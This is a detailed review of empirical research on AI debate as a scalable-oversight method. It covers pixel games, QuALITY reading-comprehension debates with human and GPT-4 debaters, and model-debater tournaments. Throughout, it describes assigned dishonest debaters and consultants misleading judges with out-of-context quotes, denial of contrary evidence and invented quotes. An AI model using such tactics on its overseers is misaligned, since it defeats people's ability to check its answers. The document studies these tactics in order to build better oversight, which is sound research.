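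For the last column, Irving and colleagues played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. The large gain therefore doesn't come from giving the liar only one chance per image. Commitment helps the honest player, who can choose pixels to defeat one particular lie instead of having to rule out all nine wrong digits with the same few pixels. Debaters in the story debates are also committed, because each must defend an assigned answer throughout.

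Most of the lies that succeeded were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9, and it was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the players could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player could otherwise have revealed a black pixel where an 8 would have a white one. The quote tools similarly can't show that something is absent from the text, which left the consultant in the case about brain implants with nothing to quote.

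The experiment supports the idea that a weak judge can learn more from true evidence chosen by two opponents than from a random sample of true evidence. It doesn't measure the value of verification, because Irving and colleagues did not test a version in which the liar could fake a pixel. The judge also needed correct labels for training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up by Kovařík that used debate to train the image classifier itself.

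Irving and colleagues also built a website for a similar game between people. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog and talk to a judge who can't see it. Each debater may reveal one pixel per game. The researchers played it only informally, but found lying extremely difficult once the players knew what they were doing.

The judge can learn a lot from one revealed pixel in this game because the debaters can make claims about all the others. If Alice says that a certain spot is green, Bob can reveal that pixel to prove her wrong, and if he doesn't, the judge can assume she is telling the truth. A false claim about a story is harder to expose this way. If a debater invents a conversation, then unless another passage contradicts it, the opponent has no line to quote against it and can only ask the debater for a verified quote.

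## What did the first experiments find in 2022?

Researchers at New York University and Stony Brook University ran two experiments on QuALITY questions in 2022. In both, judges who could read arguments for the two answers did no better than judges who couldn't.

In *A Small Negative Result on Debate*, Bowman (2022) explained that people wrote the arguments because language models still handled long texts poorly, and skilled writers would better show whether the approach could work.

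Judges could open the whole passage, but only for 90 seconds in the first experiment and five minutes per judgment in the second, far less time than they needed to read it properly. The writers' advantage over the judges was therefore extra reading time.

### One argument for each answer

For the first experiment, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, took questions from a draft of QuALITY and cut the four answers down to two. A wrong answer qualified if it met at least one of two criteria:

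- At least three of the five timed annotators had chosen it.
- More than half of the untimed annotators had named it the best distractor.

They then hired 14 experienced writers. Each writer read a passage and, for each question, argued for one of the two answers in no more than 500 characters. The writer also had to support each argument with one to three snippets from the passage, each up to 250 characters long.

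The pay encouraged persuasive writing on both sides. Writers earned $18 per passage, plus a bonus each time a judge picked their answer. The bonus was 10 cents for a correct answer and 50 cents for a wrong one, because a wrong answer is harder to defend. Nobody told the writers which answer was correct until afterwards, though they had read the story and could often work it out.

One question was what showed the humility of a space pilot named Si Pond. The correct answer is that he didn't expect to be a celebrity in a bar called the Kudos Room. The wrong answer is his quaint behavior at a banquet where he received a gold watch. The writer defending the wrong answer quoted the narrator's remark that Si would have preferred a more tangible reward, and argued that Si cared nothing for symbols of prestige. The quote is genuine, but it describes what Si would have liked rather than how he behaved.

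The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. All had scored at least 90% on a short reading test. Judges could read the question and the two answers for as long as they needed before starting a 90-second timer. When the time ran out, the text disappeared and they had 30 seconds to choose. They earned 15 cents per question and another 40 cents if they were right.

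Parrish and colleagues compared three conditions, which differed in what appeared when the timer started:

- **Passage only:** the judge saw the full text and nothing else.
- **Passage and snippets:** the judge also saw the snippets that the writers had chosen for each answer.
- **Passage, snippets and arguments:** the judge saw all of this and the two written arguments.

Three workers judged each question in each condition, and no worker judged the same question in more than one condition.

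### Snippets helped, but arguments didn't

Judges were most accurate with the snippets and no arguments, and least accurate with the passage alone. The order was the same whether two of the three judges or all three had to be right for a question to count as correctly answered.

Parrish and colleagues show these overall results as a bar chart without percentages. Their appendix gives percentages for three groups of questions, divided by how the wrong answer had qualified:

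| How the wrong answer qualified | Passage only | Passage and snippets | Passage, snippets and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| Timed annotators only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Untimed annotators only | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

The first row covers about half of the questions. For these, the snippets raised accuracy by 5.3 percentage points, and adding the arguments lowered it by 1.6 points. In the other two rows, accuracy also fell by 2.8 and 4.6 points when judges saw the arguments. Parrish and colleagues conclude that the arguments had little or no effect, rather than that they did harm.

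Even the best of these figures is well below the 89% that Pang and colleagues measured on HARD questions, although their figure was for the majority vote of three readers with no strict time limit. Those readers chose from four answers instead of two.

The judges may not have read the arguments closely. They took a median of 69 seconds to answer with the passage alone, 54 with the snippets, and 57 with the snippets and arguments. Two full-length arguments come to about 170 words, which would take most people around 40 seconds to read. Adding the arguments raised the median by only three seconds, so many judges probably skimmed or skipped them, or spent less time on everything else.

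A follow-up survey also suggests this. Of the 91 judges who completed it, 51 said they had used the arguments. Another 21 mistrusted the arguments and ignored them, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. The other 19 gave answers that fit neither group. Neither mistrusting the arguments nor reading them made a difference to accuracy. Judges who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, but this may be because careful workers were more likely to read them.

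Judges were also more likely to choose an answer with more snippets, whether or not it was right. Each extra snippet raised the share who chose the answer it supported by 4.2 points when judges could see the arguments and by 2.8 points when they could not. Every ten extra words of argument raised the share by about 1.2 points, even though arguments for correct answers were no longer than arguments for wrong ones.

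Earlier work had already given some evidence that extracts can help people without any commentary. Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models*, built programs that look for the sentence in a passage that best supports a given answer. The researchers then showed people only that sentence and asked them a four-option question from an English exam. With the most effective program, people chose the right answer 74.6% of the time when the sentence supported it, compared with 52.5% when they saw no sentence. They chose a given wrong answer 31.1% of the time when the sentence supported it, compared with 15.8% when they saw no sentence. The chosen sentences could therefore mislead people, but they increased the choice of right answers by more percentage points than the choice of wrong ones.

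### The judges could check the quotes

Debate failed in 2022 even though the quotes were genuine. Writers selected each snippet by highlighting words in the passage and clicking a button, so they couldn't invent or miscopy one.

The judges could also click on a snippet to scroll to it in the passage and see it highlighted. They could then see who was speaking and what happened just before and after, which a verified mark doesn't show. In the later debate about the visitors in Tangier, one click would have shown that the narrator, not Paul, was describing his own job.

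However, a judge had only 90 seconds to look up as many as six snippets. The written arguments could still misrepresent the story, and catching that would take some of the same 90 seconds.

The condition without arguments used the same snippets, so comparing the two conditions shows what the arguments add to genuine quotes. Parrish and colleagues did not test the effect of verifying quotes, because none of their conditions let writers make up quotes.

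### A second turn

In the first experiment, neither writer responded to the other. Parrish and colleagues suspected this was part of the problem, since the value of debate may depend on each side pointing out flaws in the other's case. The follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), kept the original arguments and added counter-arguments.

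The researchers hired professional writers to write the replies, ten according to the main text and twelve according to the appendix. Each writer saw both answers with their arguments and snippets, then replied to one of the arguments. The writer could add new snippets, again by highlighting them in the passage. Writers earned a bonus of 20 cents for each judge they won over to the correct answer and 75 cents for each judge they won over to the wrong one.

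In one story, an alien ship has captured a group of people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. In both answers, it wants to deliver the people unharmed, to its master in the correct answer and to bounty hunters in the wrong one.

In their original arguments, both writers quote the ship's remark that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. The writer for the wrong answer argues that wanting captives unharmed is typical of bounty hunters. The opposing writer points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes a line saying that the masters only want to question and examine the passengers. The writer for the wrong answer replies that the ship is clearly a trap, and quotes a character's comparison to rabbits in a snare.

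The researchers chose the judges more carefully this time. They hired 32 freelancers from 144 applicants, preferring people such as teachers, writers and lawyers, and gave them a pilot task. The judges made their first two judgments without seeing the passage, much as in later hidden-passage debates. The 16 who did best once they could see the passage went on to the main experiment.

In the main experiment, judges could open the passage for up to five minutes per judgment and could again click on a snippet to see it in the passage. They gave one judgment after the first set of arguments and another after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, they saw the snippets but no arguments. Parrish and colleagues left out the passage-only condition because the first experiment had already shown that snippets help.

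### Paying judges to abstain

Judges answered on a seven-point slider. The middle position meant abstaining, and the positions on either side showed how confident they were in the answer on that side. Parrish and colleagues let judges abstain because in some settings a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

The researchers tried two payment schemes. Under the first, simple scheme, judges could expect to earn more by abstaining unless they were at least 60% sure. Judges were more confident than the researchers expected. In a survey, some said they didn't like to appear indecisive, or thought the task was to pick the answer that sounded more correct. The second scheme raised the threshold to 75%, and the researchers reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong.

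Suppose a judge is 75% sure and moves the slider all the way to one side. Under the simple scheme, the judge gains 60 cents if right and loses 60 cents if wrong:

0.75 × $0.60 − 0.25 × $0.60 = $0.30

This is twice the 15 cents for abstaining. Under the second scheme, a right answer earns 45 cents and a wrong one costs 55 cents:

0.75 × $0.45 − 0.25 × $0.55 = $0.20

Abstaining also pays 20 cents, so full confidence no longer gives this judge any advantage.

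The arguments didn't raise the share of correct answers under either scheme:

| Judgment and payment scheme | Arguments shown? | Correct | Incorrect | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, simple | No | 74.8% | 17.1% | 8.0% |
| First, simple | Yes | 72.8% | 20.4% | 6.8% |
| After counter-arguments, simple | No | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| After counter-arguments, simple | Yes | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
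| First, abstaining encouraged | No | 63.3% | 13.7% | 23.0% |
| First, abstaining encouraged | Yes | 60.6% | 13.3% | 26.1% |
| After counter-arguments, abstaining encouraged | No | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| After counter-arguments, abstaining encouraged | Yes | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Under the simple scheme, judges with arguments were right slightly less often and wrong slightly more often than judges without them. They were also more often wrong with high confidence. When the scheme encouraged abstaining, this difference almost disappeared. Excluding abstentions, about 82% of judges' first judgments were right, with or without arguments.

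The counter-arguments didn't help either. Under the simple scheme, the share of correct answers went from 72.8% to 72.2% after judges read them. Under the second scheme, it rose from 60.6% to 64.7%, but it rose almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%, when judges saw no arguments. Most of that improvement therefore probably came from looking at the question a second time.

Parrish and colleagues tested whether any of these differences were more than chance with an analysis of variance, a method that compares differences between conditions with the variation within them. They looked at three factors: whether judges saw arguments, whether it was their first or second judgment, and which payment scheme applied. None of the three had a significant effect on accuracy, alone or in combination, when abstentions were left out. An experiment with 16 judges could miss a real difference of two or three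 points, so the result doesn't prove that arguments have no effect. But a large benefit is unlikely, since the share of correct answers was lower with arguments in all four comparisons.

### The researchers' explanations

Poor writing doesn't seem to be the reason. For the follow-up, members of the team read four of the passages and rated every argument on a scale of 1 to 10, according to whether they could think of a better one. Arguments for the correct answer averaged 7.5 and those for the wrong answer averaged 7.2. For counter-arguments, the averages were 7.9 and 7.1. Most counter-arguments also clearly responded to the other side (90% of those for the correct answer and 85% of those for the wrong one).

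Parrish and colleagues think the type of question mattered more. On questions with one plainly true answer and one false answer, writers for the correct answer could point to facts, while their opponents sometimes took facts out of context or lied. Other questions ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story. Both answers to these may be defensible, with one only somewhat better or more complete, so the arguments were more evenly matched.

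Beth Barnes, who had tried debates about a short story herself, described a related problem in a reply to Bowman's post. People who argue about what a text implies often can't say which words gave them their impression, so they can't quote those words to the judge. The evidence may also be spread over many quotes that each prove little. An honest debater then has to explain how much the quotes prove together, and whether each one adds evidence or repeats the others.

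The time limit is another possible explanation, but the evidence for it is mixed. After the first experiment, Parrish and colleagues acknowledged that 90 seconds was artificial. But in their pilot tests, limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds gave almost the same accuracy, and a five-minute limit in the follow-up didn't make the arguments useful. Bowman thought a single exchange of arguments would need an extremely careful judge, which is hard to be under time pressure. He expected a longer debate to be more forgiving, especially if the judge could influence its course.

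Because so many judges stopped trusting the arguments, Parrish and colleagues also wondered whether it was a mistake to give people misleading ones from the outset. But they noted that question-answering models already mislead people, and that this could do more harm when nobody warns them.

Under different conditions, an unreliable model helped hurried readers. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, gave people QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit and let them chat with a language model that often made mistakes. They could ask whatever they wanted, and nobody had assigned the model a wrong answer to defend. Across this task and a set of specialized exam questions, people with the model beat the model alone by about 10 points and their own unaided accuracy by up to 36 points. The experiment was small, with 100 questions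 and four people's results per task. On the QuALITY task, the researchers excluded a fifth person who scored 89% without help, while the other four averaged 49%.

Bowman took the first result as only very slight evidence that debate would be hard to use in practice. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal, replied that he strongly suspected debates with more turns could handle these questions, though the debates might have to become quite complicated. If they couldn't, he wrote, that would significantly change his view of debate or of human reasoning.

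After the follow-up failed too, Bowman said his group was still broadly optimistic about debate, but not about using it on this task with such tight limits on time and discussion. The group returned to QuALITY the next year, when Michael and colleagues hid the passage completely and let the judge decide how long each debate should last.

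## What did debates between skilled people find in 2023?

In the experiment that Michael and colleagues ran in 2023, debate did help judges, who chose the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of consultancies.

The 19 participants all worked for New York University at the time. Twelve were undergraduates on its debate team, each with at least a year of competitive debating experience. Six came from the research team, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal reasoning. They all served as both debaters and judges. Nobody judged more than one question about the same story, because they could have carried over what they learned from the first debate.

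### How a session ran

The judge began by reading the question and giving a probability for each answer. Both debaters then wrote their opening statements at the same time. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B took turns until the judge ended the debate. On each turn, the judge could write up to 750 characters to ask a question, demand a quote or tell a debater what they still had to prove. The debaters could see the judge's current probabilities.

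The website showed the judge each round's speeches only after both debaters had submitted them. Debaters arguing for the wrong answer often took longer to write, and an attentive judge could otherwise have used the delay as a clue.

The researchers gave the judge an active part after running pilot debates in which the judge had none and the debaters continued until both agreed to stop. Some judges had basic confusions that nobody cleared up, and some debaters kept arguing the same point. Many of these debates also ended too early because the honest debater overestimated how convincing the case looked to someone who hadn't read the story.

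### What a judge could score

Judges competed on a leaderboard, using the scoring rule described earlier: the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each time they continued. The two sessions about Pashkov and the Cubans show how it works. In the debate, the judge continued twice and finished 99% sure of the right answer:

log₂(0.99) − 0.05 × 2 ≈ −0.01 − 0.10 = −0.11

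In the consultancy, the judge continued ten times and finished with only 40% on the right answer:

log₂(0.40) − 0.05 × 10 ≈ −1.32 − 0.50 = −1.82

The judge of this consultancy would have scored higher, at −1, by saying 50% at the start and stopping there.

Under this rule, judges do best on average if they report the probability they believe. Michael and colleagues chose the deduction of 0.05 so that judges who are 90% sure should continue if another round is likely to add even two percentage points to their confidence. They scored each debater on the final probability the judge gave to that debater's answer, with no deduction for length, because a deduction would have given debaters who expected to lose a reason to lose quickly.

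The researchers paid everyone by the hour, so the scores affected only the leaderboard. Judges still often stopped too soon. The researchers suspect that judging another round was tiring enough to discourage judges from continuing, which they hadn't allowed for when setting the deduction.

### Accuracy, length and confidence

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, all with human judges, in four conditions. In two of those conditions, GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, replaced the human experts.

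| Condition | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | −0.89 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | −1.16 |

The difference in accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (p = 0.04). If the two methods were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 4% of the time.

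No judge could be expected to reach 100%, because some questions are flawed. To estimate a ceiling, the researchers asked the debaters, who had read the story, whether the official answer was correct. The debaters called it a toss-up 10% of the time and leaned against it another 3%. Counting each toss-up as half right gives a ceiling of about 92.5%, 8.5 points above the result for human debate.

Some judges were much more accurate than others. The two best judged a combined 36 human debates and were right in all of them, and everyone in the top half of the group was right at least 90% of the time.

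The average scores look poor compared with these accuracies. In every condition except human debate, judges would have scored higher on average by answering 50% at the start and ending the session there. The turn deduction explains only part of this, since it takes just 0.15 points off a four-round session. The rest comes from overconfidence, which is heavily penalized under logarithmic scoring. A judge who is right 80% of the time and always says 80% averages about −0.72 before deductions. If the same judge always says 99%, each mistake scores −6.64 and the average falls to −1.34.

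The average gap between judges' final confidence and their accuracy was smaller in human debates (11 points) than in human consultancies (17 points). But judges of human debates were still overconfident when they felt most certain. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right only 88% of the time.

### Consultants quoted more, and judges did worse

Consultants quoted more new text per round than the two debaters did together, and their sessions also ran longer. By the end, a consultancy had revealed an average of 5.8% of the story, compared with 3.5% for a debate. Judges still made more mistakes in consultancies, even though they saw more of the story.

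Verification can't explain this difference, because the same tool highlighted the quotes in both conditions. Michael and colleagues suggest that an opponent makes a debater's unquoted claims more credible. If one debater summarizes a scene and the other, who has read the same story, doesn't dispute it, the judge has some reason to believe the summary. A consultant has no opponent to dispute a summary, so the consultant has to rely on quotes.

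Some of the published debates fit this explanation. The judge in the Pashkov debate chose the right answer partly because the other side hadn't contested any of the evidence for it. Another debate was about why a young woman named Starre could claim an asteroid as her own. One debater quoted her saying that by common law, a small asteroid belongs to whoever is on it. The other replied that she was lying and that her grandfather had bought the asteroid for her. The judge asked for evidence of both claims, got no quote that supported either, and finished 99% sure of the first answer.

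But the study has no condition that tests the explanation directly, and consultancies may contain more quotation simply because judges asked for it. In feedback sessions, the group advised judges of consultancies to push for lots of evidence, and even to request passages from the beginning and end of the story. The judge in the Pashkov consultancy did this and used two turns on passages that didn't settle the question.

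That judge also lost patience with text the consultant had typed without highlighting, and told the consultant, "i only want to see yellow." The demand was sensible, but the consultant could meet it without showing the right passage. The consultant had copied out the line where Pashkov pockets the Cubans' invoice, but never said what Pashkov did with it later. When asked what the other side would cite, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but dismissed it as weak evidence.

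The feedback sessions had produced similar advice for dishonest consultants. They could deny that the story contained any evidence for the other answer, or appear helpful, especially if the judge was getting suspicious. Michael and colleagues traced 52% of the mistakes in consultancies to the judge's failure to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant.

Even so, dishonest consultants fooled judges only 40% of the time. They couldn't simply stay silent, since judges knew which answer each consultant was defending. If exactly half of the consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with honest ones to reach the overall accuracy of 74%.

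### GPT-4 as the expert

With GPT-4, debate had no advantage. The judges' accuracy was 78% after debates and 80% after consultancies, a difference well within chance.

GPT-4 made poor use of the story. It quoted less than half as much new text per round as people did, and it often reused quotes despite repeated instructions not to. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material had appeared before, compared with 3% in human debates. In consultancies, the figures were 26% and 2%. Judges also rated the quality of its evidence lower (2.2 out of 5, against 2.5 for people) and its responses to its opponent much lower (1.6 against 2.5).

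In GPT-4's debate on the Pashkov question, for example, the two sides quoted the same line about favoring "any disturbance close to the United States" twelve times in total over seven rounds, each claiming that it supported their answer. The judge asked for more specific evidence and told them to use up their quote allowance, with little success. The judge finally called the debate circular and ended it, 65% sure of the right answer.

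As a consultant, GPT-4 was also bad at arguing for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so and only 74% of the time when it argued for the right answer, the reverse of the pattern with people. Obvious mistakes were a strong clue that GPT-4 was lying, but when it argued honestly and made no such mistakes, judges still couldn't rule out a lie. They learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or make the case for the other answer, because its replies often revealed that it was lying.

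Michael and colleagues see a trend in these results. In debate, accuracy rises from 78% with GPT-4 to 84% with skilled people, while in consultancy it falls from 80% to 74%. If this continued with more capable experts, debate would become more useful as relying on a single expert became more dangerous. But the evidence for the trend is thin, because neither GPT-4 condition differed significantly from either human one. GPT-4 also differed from the students in more than skill. The researchers point out that its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, which may be why it was so bad at lying.

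Two of them later tested the idea by training models to argue better. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that judges became more accurate as models learned to win debates, but not as models learned to persuade as consultants.

### How firm is the ten-point gap?

With samples of this size, the true advantage of debate could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 20 points. The four conditions also allow six pairwise comparisons, and a p-value of 0.04 would not be significant after correcting for all six. This problem is less serious because human debate against human consultancy was the study's main comparison.

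The more serious weakness is that the researchers didn't assign sessions to the four conditions at random. They collected data from February to August 2023 but didn't develop the consultancy baseline until June or add GPT-4 until July. The group of participants changed over those months, and some people worked much faster than others.

Judges had practiced on human debates for months before consultancies began, and it is unclear which condition this favored. Their general experience should have helped consultancy, but they were still learning how to question a consultant, which should have given debate an advantage.

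The sessions weren't independent, because the researchers usually drew several questions from each story and sometimes ran more than one debate on the same question. If a few easy stories produced most of the correct judgments, the effective sample size would be smaller than the number of sessions.

Michael and colleagues made two checks. They first compared how much judges' results varied overall and within a single story or question. The variance was similar in both cases. For human debates, it was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within stories, and for human consultancies it was 0.20 and 0.19. If the choice of story largely determined the outcome, the variance within stories should have been much lower than the overall variance.

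The second check accounted for the changing group of judges. The researchers fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each condition while allowing some judges to be better than others, both overall and in particular conditions. The estimates are in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For a typical judge, the estimate was 1.8 for human debate and 0.7 lower for human consultancy, or about 86% and 75% accuracy. The difference was still statistically significant, but only just (p = 0.0487).

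The model adjusts for who was judging, but not for who was debating or how much practice the judge had had. The result therefore probably isn't due to better judges happening to judge the debates, but the late start of the consultancies could still have affected it.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) argue in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that consultancy can be an artificially weak baseline when the consultant has to defend an answer it would not endorse.

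The human results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose judges would still be right 88% of the time with an honest consultant and 60% of the time with a dishonest one. A consultant who was honest in 86% of cases would then bring them to the same accuracy as debate:

0.86 × 88% + 0.14 × 60% ≈ 84%

The break-even point is probably lower in practice, because judges who knew that the consultant was usually honest would trust them more.

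Michael and colleagues list further limits. Their debaters knew more about the story than the judge but didn't reason better, and all the questions were about short science fiction. In a later talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, one of the researchers again cautioned that the result came from a single domain.

The judges also started with no strong opinion about the answer. Two later studies, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), tested people who already held beliefs about the topic. Both found that debate helped human judges more than consultancy did.

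Finally, the debaters on the wrong side may not have argued as well as possible. There may be dishonest strategies that would beat an honest opponent, and students debating in their working hours may have missed them or given up too easily. In one debate, the debater with the wrong answer had run out of arguments by the second round and just asked the judge to vote for them because it would make them happy. Michael and colleagues think that such strategies, if they exist, may not be found until AI systems can debate well and are trained hard to win.

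## What did debates between language models find?

Debate also helped judges when language models replaced the human debaters. In the largest experiment, people who read a debate between two copies of GPT-4-Turbo chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% after a consultancy. Khan and colleagues ran this experiment in December 2023 and published it in 2024. They also used models as judges, which made it easier to test many debaters of different skill and see whether more persuasive ones help or hurt the judge.

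### How the models picked their arguments

GPT-4-Turbo, one of OpenAI's most capable models at the time, played both debaters and the consultant. Every session lasted three rounds. The consultant could write 300 words per round, as many as the two debaters combined.

Khan and colleagues used the selection method described earlier with 16 candidate arguments for each turn (best-of-16 sampling). The scoring model, a second copy of GPT-4-Turbo, read each candidate next to a one-sentence dummy reply from the opponent: "My answer is the best choice and my opponent is wrong." It then gave a probability that the debater's answer was right, and the candidate with the highest probability went into the debate.

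In one story, a man named Corrigan meets Ildwar Gorb, who claims to come from another planet. A debater had to argue that Corrigan doesn't see Gorb as a hero. One candidate quoted Corrigan's suspicion that he was being conned and his curt goodbye, and the scoring model gave it a probability of 99.98%. Another quoted Corrigan's grudging respect for Gorb's cleverness and lost with 95.4%.

This procedure selects for whatever convinces someone who hasn't read the story. A debater with the wrong answer gets the same help as one with the right answer.

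### Accuracy with human and model judges

Khan and colleagues recruited 30 human judges through the company Pareto and kept 21 of them. They chose people who tended to agree with the other judges and explained their decisions well. They didn't select for accuracy, because a developer overseeing a more knowledgeable model wouldn't know the correct answers. The judges got no feedback after their initial training. Over four weeks, they made 953 judgements on 47 questions.

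In the static half of the design, the judge read a finished transcript. A consultant needs someone to respond to, so in static consultancies GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions and a person made the final decision. In the interactive half, the human judge could comment after each round.

| Judge | Naive baseline | Consultancy | Debate | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89% (borrowed from Pang and colleagues) |
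| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

Human judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. Accuracy was the same in static and interactive debates. This surprised the researchers, because a judge who can ask questions can steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear.

The 60% naive baseline comes from a separate test in January 2024, with 480 judgements on 24 other questions. Judges couldn't see the same question twice, so the researchers needed new ones. The 28-point gain over this baseline therefore comes from comparing results on two different sets of questions, one of them small. If the wording gave away the answer to five of the 24 questions and judges guessed on the rest, they would score about 60%. The comparison with consultancy is more reliable because both conditions used the same 47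 questions.

It is also hard to say how close human judges came to the accuracy of someone who had read the story. By the formula given earlier, debate recovered (88 − 60) ÷ (89 − 60), or about 97%, of the gap. But 89% is only a lower bound for the expert baseline. If careful readers would have got every question right, debate recovered 70%. With model judges, Khan and colleagues found that debate recovered about 60% of the gap on a larger set of 400 questions.

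The researchers also found this result in several earlier rounds of testing. Over five weeks, they tried out different prompts, word limits and ways of choosing arguments, with new questions each time. Human accuracy in static debates was always between 86% and 92%, and debate beat consultancy whenever they tested both. Michael and colleagues had found no advantage for GPT-4 debates earlier that year. Best-of-16 selection can't fully explain the difference between the two studies, because GPT-4 debated without it in the earliest of these tests.

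Human judges were also slightly underconfident after debates, unlike the students in the 2023 experiment, who were overconfident. Khan and colleagues found that 65% of judgements in static debates were made with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those were right. Pooling several people's judgements on the same question, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy in debates to between 95% and 98%. Of the 16 judges who completed a survey, 75% said debates were easier to judge than consultancies.

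Model judges were overconfident under every protocol. They also tended to favor an answer because of its position, so the researchers had them judge each transcript twice, with the answers swapped the second time.

### More persuasive debaters, more accurate judges

Debate can only work for future systems if it keeps working as debaters get more persuasive. Khan and colleagues tested this with a tournament between 20 debaters built from GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and two versions of Anthropic's Claude. They varied the number of candidate arguments and whether a critic helped with revisions. Each pair debated every question twice, swapping answers in between, so that no debater won just by getting the easier side.

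The researchers turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. The ratings predict how often one player beats another:

chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

The rating scale sets plain Claude 2.1 at zero. GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 had an average rating of 141 across the model judges, and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 had −60. The rating formula predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of debates against GPT-3.5-Turbo at these settings.

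A rating measures only how often the judge picks a debater's answer, so the researchers could calculate it without knowing which answers were correct. They then used the correct answers to give each debater two more ratings, one for arguing the right side and one for arguing the wrong side. Debaters were more persuasive on the right side, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters.

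They next had each debater argue against a copy of itself, on questions the tournament hadn't used. The higher the debater's rating, the more often the judge chose the right answer. This was true with GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges, though GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate.

Consultants showed the opposite pattern, with more persuasive ones making the judge less accurate. The arithmetic of consultancy helps to explain how this can happen:

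accuracy = (share of judges who believe a right consultant + share who reject a wrong one) ÷ 2

Accuracy with consultants fell because selecting among more candidate arguments made consultants more persuasive, especially those arguing for wrong answers. Equal gains on both sides would have cancelled out and left accuracy unchanged. Khan and colleagues suggest that models trained on human approval already argue well for true answers and badly for false ones, so arguments for false answers have more room to improve. In a debate, the judge can side with only one debater, so only the difference in their persuasiveness affects the decision.

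Arnesen and colleagues object that, in these results, the relationship between skill and accuracy in debate is unclear among the strongest debaters, those based on GPT-4-Turbo. They also object that the model judge was too gullible to make consultancy a fair comparison, since it agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. A judge who accepts 90% of consultants can be right at most 60% of the time, by believing all of the right ones and 80% of the wrong ones. The 54% accuracy for consultancy therefore depends heavily on this judge. The ten-point advantage with human judges is a better measure of how much an opponent helps.

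Human judges provided some support for the finding about debaters. In a further test with 32 questions and 519 judgements, people judged debates between weaker models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 2.1. They were less accurate than in any of the tests with GPT-4 models, and their accuracy was nearly the same for both weaker models, although model judges had rated Claude 2.1 far higher. People and models evidently don't find quite the same things persuasive.

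Selecting from 32 candidate arguments instead of 16 did not make GPT-4-Turbo more persuasive. The link between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy was weaker when a model other than the judge picked the arguments. Khan and colleagues call the tournament "weak evidence" that debate favors the truth when both sides argue as well as possible.

### Stronger debaters quoted more

The more persuasive debaters also used the quote tool better. Within each family of models, debaters that picked the best of several arguments, or revised their arguments with a critic's help, used more verified quotes on average. GPT-4-Turbo had a notably low share of unverified quotes, and Khan and colleagues think this is probably one reason it beat the other models. Claude used the most quotes, but they were shorter.

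Weaker debaters repeated quotes more often and made up more of them. To separate invented quotes from copying errors, the researchers counted a quote as fake only if it was more than seven words long and had no matching run of words in the story. GPT-4-Turbo produced fewer fake quotes than Claude or GPT-3.5-Turbo.

These patterns fit the idea that judges reward evidence they can trust, but they don't show how much the quotes contributed. The scoring model's selection would favor verified quotes even if human judges ignored the marks. Better models probably also choose more relevant passages and explain them more clearly. The researchers also ran debates without the quote tool, which are needed to separate these effects.

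### Training the debaters and the judge

Best-of-16 selects among a model's arguments without changing the model. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports an attempt to train Claude 2 to debate. Earlier attempts at Anthropic had failed because models didn't engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds. Radhakrishnan therefore had each debater write a single opening argument that also answered the most obvious objections.

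The training used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behavior that earned a high reward. The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

reward for A = judge's logit for A − judge's logit for B

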